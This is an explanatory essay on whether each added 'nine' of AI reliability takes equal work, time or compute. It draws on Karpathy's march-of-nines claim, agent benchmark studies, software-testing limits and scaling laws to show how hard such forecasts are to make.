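# Does each additional nine of AI reliability take as long as the last?

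## What a nine of reliability is, and the claim about how long each one takes

Engineers often describe how reliable a system is by counting the nines in its success rate. A web host whose servers are up 99.9% of the time has three nines, and one with 99.99% uptime has four. AI developers now count nines too, because AI systems write production code, issue refunds and drive cars. A system that fails one time in ten may be acceptable in a demonstration, but not for most of that work. Developers also have a rule of thumb that each additional nine takes as much work as the one before or, in a looser version, as much time. If the looser version is true, anyone who knows how fast a system gained its first nines can estimate when it will have enough for a given job.

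The *failure rate*, f, is the share of attempts at a defined set of tasks that fail. The number of nines is −log₁₀ f, so each additional nine divides the failure rate by ten.

| Success rate | Failure rate | Nines | Failures in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 4 | 1 |

Rates in between have fractions of a nine, so 95% success is 1.3 nines and 50% is 0.3. Halving the failure rate always adds 0.3 of a nine, so a full nine takes about 3.3 halvings. As the last column shows, the step from one nine to two removes 900 failures in 10,000 attempts, while the step from three to four removes nine. If every nine takes the same amount of work, the work per avoided failure goes up tenfold with each nine.

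### Karpathy's claim

The best-known statement of the rule comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why it had taken a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to cars that drive themselves on public roads. Karpathy answered with a phrase used in self-driving work, the "march of nines". He said a demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." In his five years at Tesla, he said, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", though he did not know the number. The rule is one of his reasons for expecting capable AI agents (systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions) to be about ten years away.

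He offered no measurements, and he limited the rule to work in which failure has serious consequences. That includes production software, where one mistake can open a security hole and leak millions of people's personal data, but not casual programming, where someone lets an AI write the code and barely reads it.

Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have, so putting AI to work in a new field should be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy was not sure he agreed. He granted that language models are more general than a special-purpose driving system, but said they are still fallible and have many gaps to fill. If Patel is right, work in each new field would start further along, but each remaining nine could still take as long as the last.

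Some retellings change Karpathy's claim. Zabihi (2025), in *The March of Nines*, wrote that each nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined, though the same post later quotes Karpathy saying that every nine is the same amount. If the first nine takes one unit of work, five nines take five units under Karpathy's rule. Under Zabihi's version, they take 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, or sixteen in total. In a blog post also titled *The March of Nines*, on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reports that some technologists think each nine takes ten times the effort of the last in some cases, which would bring the total for five nines to 11,111 units. He distinguishes this from the equal-work rule, which he calls workplace folklore. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer who wrote a guest post for VentureBeat, stayed close to Karpathy's claim with the phrase "comparable engineering effort".

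### Work, compute and calendar time

Karpathy claims that each additional nine takes the same amount of work. People also use the same slogan to claim that each nine takes the same amount of compute (the calculation used to train or run a model) or the same amount of calendar time. Any of these three claims can be true while the others are false.

Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, gave an early form of the compute claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He argued that agents had not taken off because they lacked "nines of reliability", and that the next increase in model scale might bring the extra one. On this view, developers gain a nine by training a larger model, and the question is whether each nine requires the same multiple of the previous compute or the same additional amount. The calendar claim is that the failure rate falls tenfold over equal stretches of time, which means that it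 also halves at regular intervals. If it halves every six months, each nine takes about 20 months.

Equal work per nine means equal time per nine only if the rate of work stays constant. Suppose each nine takes 100 engineer-years. A company that keeps 100 engineers gains one nine a year. A company that starts with 100 and doubles its staff each year gains one nine in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. A company that starts with 100 and halves its staff each year gains one nine in the first year but never reaches a second, because its total effort never reaches 200 engineer-years.

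In general:

nines gained per year = effort per year ÷ effort per nine

Each nine takes the same time only if the top and bottom of that fraction change in proportion, which can happen even when each nine takes more work than the last. If each nine takes ten times the compute of the last, and developers' compute grows tenfold every three years, a nine arrives every three years. Evenly spaced nines in the past are therefore weak evidence that each took equal work. Predicting dates from Karpathy's rule also requires a forecast of effort, which has been far from constant in AI.

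### Why chained work needs more nines

Douglas cared about nines because agents do things in sequence. If a task has n independent steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | effectively 0 |
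| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals. When the failure rate per step, f, is small, pⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᶠ, which depends only on the number of steps times the failure rate. A task ten times as long therefore needs one more nine per step to succeed about as often. So discussions of agents' reliability and of the length of task they can finish are often about the same quantity.

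Real agents break the formula's assumptions, though not all in the same direction. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of long agent runs, found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. Raising the early accuracy to the power n would therefore overestimate how often long runs succeed. However, part of the fall may result from a single mistake, since the first error tended to come about a third of the way through and the agents rarely recovered from it.

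Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect. Mungel warns that outages in services on which many steps depend, such as log-in systems, will cause most failures unless engineers harden them. If the only failures come from a log-in service that is down for 1% of runs and stops every step, each step fails 1% of the time, yet a run of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, not the 37% the formula gives. Improving the individual steps would not help the 1% of runs that fail.

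An error also doesn't have to ruin the whole task. By the formula, a system with six nines of reliability per step would still fail a million-step task more often than it succeeded. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed a task of that length by giving each step to a separate model call, discarding any response that showed warning signs, and generating another. Repeating individual steps, which takes little compute, made the system more reliable than one long unbroken run would have been.

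### Slips and hard cases

Whether repetition helps depends on how the failures are spread across tasks, which an average success rate doesn't show. A 70% success rate can mean that 70% of the tasks always succeed and the rest never do, or that every task succeeds 70% of the time. In the first system the failures are *hard cases*, tasks that the system fails on nearly every attempt. In the second they are *slips*, failures on tasks that it completes on other attempts. It takes more than one attempt per task to tell the two systems apart, and three are enough.

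| | Failures are all hard cases | Failures are all slips |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved in all three of three attempts | 70% | 34% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts | 70% | 97% |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built a score on this idea. They run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and average the results over tasks. The all-hard-cases system scores the maximum of 1, and the all-slips system scores 0.16. The all-hard-cases system doesn't succeed more often, but its user can learn which tasks not to give it, which isn't possible with the all-slips system.

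Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts can correct occasional slips. In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a vote among five copies of a model cut the error per action from 5% to 0.11%, almost exactly the 0.12% expected if the copies' errors were independent. That is a gain of more than one and a half nines, with five times as many calls and no new model. The same vote is useless on hard cases, because if a model gets a task right one time in twenty, a majority of five independent attempts is right only about once in 860 tries. Hard cases need a better model, better tools, or a person to take them over.

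*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) gives data on how failures divide between the two kinds. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and software tasks that need about 20 tool calls each, on which 22 models made three runs per task. Of the 2,286 pairs of model and task with three runs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65.0% failed every time and 22.5% gave mixed results. The average success rate was 24%. If every pair had shared that rate, 54% would have given mixed results, so the records are much closer to the hard-case picture. About 85% of failures came from pairs that never succeeded.

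Lee focuses on the other 15%. Successful runs on a task tend to use the same tools, and within the mixed pairs the failed runs strayed further from that common set. One call outside the set made the next 22.7 percentage points more likely to fall outside it too. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points without changing the model. Lee argues that failures of ability call for better models and failures of reliability for constraints on the run. On Toolathlon, though, most of the gap to the first nine is due to ability.

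Running each task only three times inflates the count of hard cases, because a model that solves a task one time in ten has a 73% chance of failing it three times in a row. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes the same problem for a small coding agent that failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. Eight more runs per task with a modified agent solved seven of the 83 at least once, about as many as chance would produce. Showing with 95% confidence that a task's success rate is below one in ten takes 29 straight failures, and few benchmarks run each task that many times.

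The distinction also explains why Douglas changed his mind. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, from May 2025, he said that, in retrospect, missing nines were probably not what limited agents. He said agents lacked context and struggled with changes across many files and with loosely defined work, problems that are mostly hard cases. His colleague Trenton Bricken still thought the missing nines were the limit. He pointed out that models do far more when someone sets them up and prompts them well, as one would expect if their failures were largely slips.

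### A nine belongs to a set of tasks

A system's success rate depends on which tasks are counted, so its number of nines can change even if the system doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. They dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, and every agent's accuracy was higher on the remaining 26.

The number of nines also depends on the unit. Kelly puts human drivers at roughly one injury collision per million miles, which is six nines per mile, but two nines per year for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year. Patel similarly told Karpathy that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, while a coding agent with the same error rate per word would make one much sooner because it writes continuously.

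Counting nines also treats all kinds of failure alike. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a study of 900 agent runs, starts from the observation that 75% accuracy doesn't show whether the failures in the other 25% are recoverable or catastrophic. If nearly all of an agent's failures are misformatted replies, cutting those tenfold gains it most of a nine, even if it deletes customer databases as often as before. Karpathy gave no unit or list of what counted as a failure for his figure of two or three nines at Tesla, so nobody outside the company can check it against a log of miles driven.

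## Three ways a failure rate can fall, and why early data cannot tell them apart

If each additional nine takes the same amount of time, the failure rate falls exponentially. It can also follow a curve on which later nines take far longer, or one on which they are never reached. All three curves look much alike over the first few years.

| Shape | Failure rate at time t | When the next nine arrives |
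|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential decline | f₀ × 2^(−t/T), where T is the halving time | After 3.32T, every time |
| Power law in time | f₁ × t^(−a) | When the total elapsed time reaches 10^(1/a) times its present value |
| Decline to a floor c | c + (f₀ − c) × 2^(−t/T) | Later than 3.32T, and never if the floor is more than a tenth of the current failure rate |

The 3.32 is the number of halvings in a tenfold cut. On a power law with a = 1, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so if one nine arrives after four years, the next arrives after 40 years and the third after 400. With a = 2, each additional nine multiplies the elapsed time by about 3.2 instead of ten, and with a = 0.5 it multiplies it by 100. On the curve with a floor, only the part of the failure rate above the floor keeps halving, so a system with a 5% floor never gets beyond 1.3 nines.

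Ordinary software has followed the slower curves. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total running time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. That is roughly a power law in testing time with a = 0.53. On that curve, another nine would take about 80 times all the testing done so far. Their explanation is that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fix lowers the failure rate less. They also report that the failure rate of some large systems approaches a floor, because after a long history of fixes the next one is as likely to add a fault as to remove one. In AI benchmarks, wrong reference answers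 can also create a floor by causing correct replies to fail.

The shape of the curve also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli fitted a line to data from a debugging experiment. In the program they discuss most, each bug removed cut the failure rate about fourfold, so the rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs removed. But a bug that causes one failure in a million inputs takes about a million inputs to find. Each bug therefore takes about four times as much testing to find as the last, and the same curve plotted against test inputs is a power law with exponent *a* close to 1.

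### A worked example

Suppose someone tests a system once a year, and it fails on 40% of tasks in the first year and 20% in the second. All three shapes can pass exactly through both points.

| Year | Steady exponential, halving yearly | Power law, a = 1 | Decline to a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 13.3% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 5% | 10% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 8% | 6.2% |
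| 6 | 1.25% | 6.7% | 5.5% |

The system reaches 99% success early in year seven on the exponential, in year 40 on the power law, and never with the floor.

The third year's test is unlikely to show which curve is right. For a test of n independent tasks with success rate s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), the formula Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for tests marked right or wrong. With 200 tasks and a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14% and contains all three predictions. The first two measurements have errors too, so a third-year prediction made from them by assuming an exponential has a standard error of about 3 points. Telling 10% from 11.4% in year three would take about 1,900 tasks even if the first two measurements were exact.

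By year six, a 200-task test would usually show that the exponential was wrong, if it was. It would not distinguish the power law from the floor, because their predictions differ by only 1.2 points. Those two curves cross between years seven and eight, and at the crossing no test of any size could tell them apart, even though only the power law eventually reaches two nines.

A power law's forecast also depends on the date from which time is counted, and few people would agree on when work on a given AI ability began. The table counts from a year before the first test. If the count starts 20 years before the test instead, a power law through the same first two points (a = 14) gives a failure rate of 1.7% in year six, close to the exponential's 1.25%.

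Using the same tasks every year reduces the error somewhat. Miller shows that comparing two models question by question gives a smaller error if they tend to do badly on the same questions. In his example, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by a third, which cuts the standard error by about 18%. Related tasks increase the error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he accounted for this grouping.

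### Real measurements have the same problem

Three years of data is a realistic amount. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted several curves to the best scores achieved over time on well-known tests. It had seven points for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It compared the curves by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. A logistic curve (the symmetrical S-shape) scored 25.9, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S-shape) 26.1 and a straight line 27.0. By the usual convention, a difference of less than two is too small to pick one curve over another.

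The logistic curve levels off at 94%, which implies a 6% floor on the failure rate, while the straight line must eventually pass 100%. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, eight data points were enough to reject the straight line but not to choose between the S-curves. The best fit for the coding test HumanEval had an impossible ceiling of 104%. The fitted ceilings are therefore poor evidence of the real floors on failure rates.

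The same dispute has arisen over agents. METR, a research non-profit, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. An exponential fitted METR's early data very well, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) noted that a curve that later levels off looks very similar to an exponential at the start, so it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

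Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, then fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and found that growth had already passed its steepest point in June 2025. Their S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but they acknowledged that the two curves were fitted by minimising different quantities. They presented a plateau as plausible, but not established, because data alone could not rule out either curve. METR has since added models to its plot, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reproduce the plot in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and still describe the increase as exponential. That counts against a plateau as early as the S-curve suggested, but not against a later one.

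The debugging data show more plainly how early points can mislead. In Butler and Finelli's main example, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 11% to 0.26% over the first three versions of the program, an average cut of nineteenfold per version. At that pace, the sixth version would have failed about once in three million inputs, but it failed about once in 1,300.

### Log-odds

Many analyses of AI progress avoid percentages and use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate.

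| Success rate | Log-odds | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.40 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.31 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 2.30 |

Suppose the log-odds of success start at b and rise by k every year, forming a straight line on a log-odds plot. The failure rate after t years is then 1/(1 + e^(b+kt)). When the success rate is high, the 1 added to e^(b+kt) hardly matters, and the failure rate is close to e^−(b+kt). It therefore declines exponentially, halving about every 0.69/k years and falling tenfold, which adds a nine, about every 2.3/k years.

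At lower success rates, the 1 does matter. With k = 1, going from 50% to 90% success takes 2.2 years and cuts the failure rate only fivefold. The next 2.4 years cut it tenfold, to 1%. An exponential fitted to the fall in failure rate from 50% to 10% gives 3.1 years per nine, but the long-run figure is 2.3. So on a straight log-odds line, the nines after the first come faster than early failure rates suggest.

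That only helps if the line is straight. On a log-odds plot, a power law gradually flattens, and a curve with a 5% failure floor levels off at log-odds of 2.9. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability scale, assumes that log-odds rise linearly with capability. If capability on that scale also rises steadily over time, every benchmark's failure rate eventually falls exponentially. This is not evidence against a floor, because the formula lets every score approach 100%.

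METR's standard method similarly assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. When Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, using results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks, they found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks were barely harder for the models than tasks of a few minutes. The bent curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, on all 12 of their measures. They warn that longer tasks might bring new flat or steep stretches, which a straight line fitted to the present tasks would not reveal.

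### How many trials it takes to show a nine

The curves separate most clearly at high success rates, where measuring the failure rate takes the most trials. If a system fails with probability f, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/f. So after n trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations.

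| Claim | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| At least 99% success | 300 |
| At least 99.9% | 3,000 |
| At least 99.99% | 30,000 |

Each nine takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate as the last, even if it takes no longer to achieve. Demonstrating 99% success with 95% confidence takes about 300 straight successes, or about 475 trials if one fails. A system also has to be well past a nine to have a good chance of demonstrating it. With a true success rate of exactly 99%, it has a 5% chance of 300 straight successes, and at 99.9% the chance is 74%. At the same confidence level, a perfect score on 200 tasks shows only that the failure rate is below 1.5%, and METR's 228 tasks are similarly too few to support a 99% time horizon.

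Repeated runs of the same task are not independent trials, so they are a poor substitute for testing more tasks. Suppose a system always fails on 2% of the tasks that users bring and always succeeds on the rest, so its true failure rate is 2%. On 300 separate tasks, it has a 0.2% chance of a perfect score. On 30 tasks with ten runs each, which is also 300 runs, it has a 55% chance, because that is how often 30 tasks include none that it fails.

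In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculated from each model's success curve and the length of each task that the share would be about 60% if runs were independent. Part of the excess comes from differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length, and those differences make repeated runs a poor substitute for more tasks.

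More runs reduce the random part of the error. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from which questions are in the test.

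Those questions also have to resemble the work the system will do. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without failure when the tasks come from a stated pattern of use.

### Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini applied this reasoning to the failure rates that safety engineers demand, such as civil aviation's best-known requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They imagined an observer who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without a failure, assumes that it fails at a constant rate, and began with no opinion about that rate. For this observer, the chance that the program runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000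 is one half.

To have an even chance of running for the next billion hours without a failure, a system therefore needs a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Running copies in parallel shortens the test, but Butler and Finelli calculated that 10,000 copies of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

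An observer can start with a favourable opinion instead, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts. They looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief and found each kind too weak. For example, if a development method has succeeded in ten out of ten attempts, an observer who started with no opinion would give the next attempt an 11/12 chance of success. Running several versions of a program written by separate teams, and taking a vote between them, produces fewer failures than running one version. But the improvement is much smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, partly because an input that is difficult for one team's program tends to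 be difficult for the others.

They claimed that nobody could know software was very reliable until it had a very long record in use. They did not claim that such software cannot exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990.

Most AI work takes less time to test. A customer-service agent that handles 3,000 requests a day gets enough trials in one day to demonstrate 99.9% reliability, if the requests are independent, someone checks every outcome, and none fails. However, all of those trials have to be on the same version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failures. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months has to start a new count each time, or argue that the old record still applies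 to the new model.

The two returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they denied having set a fixed numerical limit, such as the 10⁻⁴ failures per demand that others had attributed to them. They wrote that what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheaper computing had also made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then became whether the test itself could be trusted, particularly the part that judges each output. AI evaluations depend on such judges too. If a grader wrongly fails one correct answer in 500, even a perfect system has only a 0.25% chance of 3,000 straight successes.

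## How much compute each additional nine costs

Few companies publish how many engineer-years a nine took them. Compute is easier to count, and since at least 2017 researchers have measured how AI models' errors fall with more training data and compute. The resulting formulas are called *scaling laws*. For some tasks, we can use these laws to estimate how much compute another nine requires, then use the growth of developers' compute to estimate how long it will take.

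### How loss falls with data and compute

Most scaling laws for language models describe *loss*, not how often the model fails. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if p was 100%, 0.69 if p was 50%, and 2.3 if p was 10%. Researchers report the average loss over a long text, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token.

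*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, gives the usual formula:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C can be the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) or compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large C becomes, because text is never fully predictable. For example, no model can be sure whether a writer's next word will be "big" or "large". The rest of the loss follows a power law in C, so each doubling of C cuts it by the same fraction, which depends on the exponent α.

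Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured such curves for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models on portions of a data set, each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the best model size for each portion. Theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1 against the amount of data, but they found 0.066 for models that predict the next word. Two different network designs gave almost the same exponent, and across their tests better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper.

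Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Their fit had no term for irreducible loss, although they noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that an exponent of 0.05 makes compute rise as the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy means one divided by the loss. Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. On Kaplan's chart, a millionfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 6 to 3. Cutting the loss tenfold would take 10²⁰ times the compute.

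At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and did fit an irreducible loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in equal proportion as compute (C) grows. Each then grows roughly as the square root of compute, so the part of the loss above 1.69, the limit their formula gives for infinite compute, falls about as C^(−0.15). Halving that part takes about 100 times the compute. For their best model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, which infinite compute would reduce by only 13%. These numbers are rough. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, found that this fit was inconsistent with the other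 two methods Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

The exponents of 0.05 and 0.15 conflict less than they seem to. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all earlier studies get about 0.05 if they fit a power law with no irreducible loss. Leaving that term out can make the exponent look less than half its true size, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) plotted Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws together and found similar slopes between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² training operations, but strong divergence outside that range.

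Loss is unusually predictable from compute. OpenAI fitted a law relating the two, including a term for loss that more compute can't remove, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of computer code.

### Why loss is not the failure rate

A floor on loss does not imply a floor on the failure rate. A model that never learns to guess a novelist's next adjective may still do every sum correctly. So neither Kaplan's exponent nor Hoffmann's loss floor of 1.69 directly measures how often a model will fail at a task.

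Failure rates can also change much faster than loss does. Some abilities, such as adding four-digit numbers, had seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attributed this to how tests score answers. If a model's loss on each token of the correct answer is ℓ, it produces that token with probability e^(−ℓ). As with an agent's chained steps, an answer of n tokens is right only if every token is, which happens with probability e^(−nℓ) if the tokens are independent.

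| Loss per answer token | Success on one token | Success on a 10-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% |

When loss per token falls from 1 to 0.1, the chance of getting a ten-token answer right rises from almost zero to more than a third. A chart of accuracy against model size would show a sudden jump, even though loss per token was falling smoothly.

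This helps much less once the model usually succeeds. When nℓ is small, the failure rate is close to nℓ, so cutting the loss tenfold adds only one nine. If the loss on answer tokens falls as C^(−a), so does the failure rate at high reliability, and each additional nine takes 10^(1/a) times as much compute. Longer answers need a lower loss to reach any given success rate, but they don't change this multiple.

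Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four GPT-3-family models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, accuracy rose sharply with size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. The researchers acknowledged that tokens are not independent, but found that approximating them as independent matched the pattern.

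The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that counting wrong tokens is a poor test of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 for 4237 + 5487 gets only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. Counting wrong tokens gives a smoother measure that may help to forecast progress, but the objection is right for anyone who depends on the answer, because the sum is still wrong.

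### Exponents measured on error rates

Some studies have fitted power laws to error rates instead of loss. Hestness and colleagues fitted error rates against the amount of training data. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) fitted them against compute, using results from 1,058 research papers. If the error rate falls as C^(−a), where C is the amount of data or compute, each additional nine takes 10^(1/a) times as much data or compute.

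| Error | Measured against | Exponent | Increase needed for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label not among the model's top five (ImageNet) | Training images | 0.488 | 110 times |
| Top label wrong (ImageNet) | Training images | 0.309 | 1,700 times |
| Characters wrong in speech recognition | Training speech | 0.299 | 2,200 times |
| Tokens wrong in translation | Training text | 0.128 | 65 million times |
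| Question answering (SQuAD) | Hardware used in training | 0.13 | 50 million times |
| ImageNet error | Compute for one pass through the network | 0.11 | 1 billion times |

ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs. The same models' top-five error on it falls much faster than their top-one error, so the compute needed for each additional nine depends on what counts as a failure.

Compute requirements grow faster than data requirements, because bigger data sets also need bigger models. In the ImageNet experiments of Hestness and colleagues, the best model size grew as the 0.573 power of the number of images. If the compute per image grows in proportion to model size, total compute grows as the 1.573 power of the number of images, and adding a nine by cutting top-one error tenfold takes about 120,000 times the compute.

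Thompson's figures are even less certain. They come from comparing models with many different designs, and compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet results. The 95% interval for the increase in compute needed per nine runs from 10 million-fold to about 80 trillion-fold. For translation and object detection, the fitted exponent was around 0.02, which would mean a nine takes 10⁵⁰ times the hardware. That more likely means compute alone has done little to improve those scores.

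A fitted power law may also stop holding before the next nine. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google (2021) found that ImageNet error followed a power law in compute over more than two orders of magnitude, but their largest models made more errors than it predicted. They added a constant to the formula because their results implied that even an infinitely large model would make some errors. Their best model reached 90.45% accuracy, just past the first nine. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model for this reason, and most of the compute figures in the table are extrapolations well beyond the data.

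### Equal time per nine from growing compute

Steady growth in compute can turn a power law into evenly spaced nines. Suppose that the failure rate is proportional to C^(−a) and that compute grows g-fold a year. After t years, the failure rate is

f(t) = f₀ × g^(−at)

which is a steady exponential decline. It has fallen tenfold when g^(at) = 10, so

time per nine = 1 / (a × log₁₀ g) years

With a = 0.5 and g = 5, every nine takes 1/(0.5 × 0.699), or 2.9 years.

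Forethought's January 2025 essay cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year and that better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these amount to about twelvefold growth a year in *effective compute*.

| Exponent a | Compute for one nine | Years per nine if compute doubles yearly | If it grows fourfold | If it grows twelvefold |
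|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,200 times | 11 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.11 | 1.2 billion times | 30 | 15 | 8.4 |
| 0.05 | 10²⁰ times | 66 | 33 | 19 |

An exponent of a = 0.5 is at the favourable end of the values measured on errors. Training compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Before counting any improvement in algorithms, that increase would add 0.9 of a nine per generation at a = 0.5 and 0.2 of a nine at a = 0.11.

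Better algorithms have the same effect as more compute in this calculation. Ord argues in the essay that they reduce the compute needed for a given result without changing how steeply that requirement rises as results improve. Nobody knows how well the threefold rate applies to the hardest remaining errors. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of algorithmic progress on ImageNet were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2-fold a year, but suspected that the gain might be smaller at the cutting edge.

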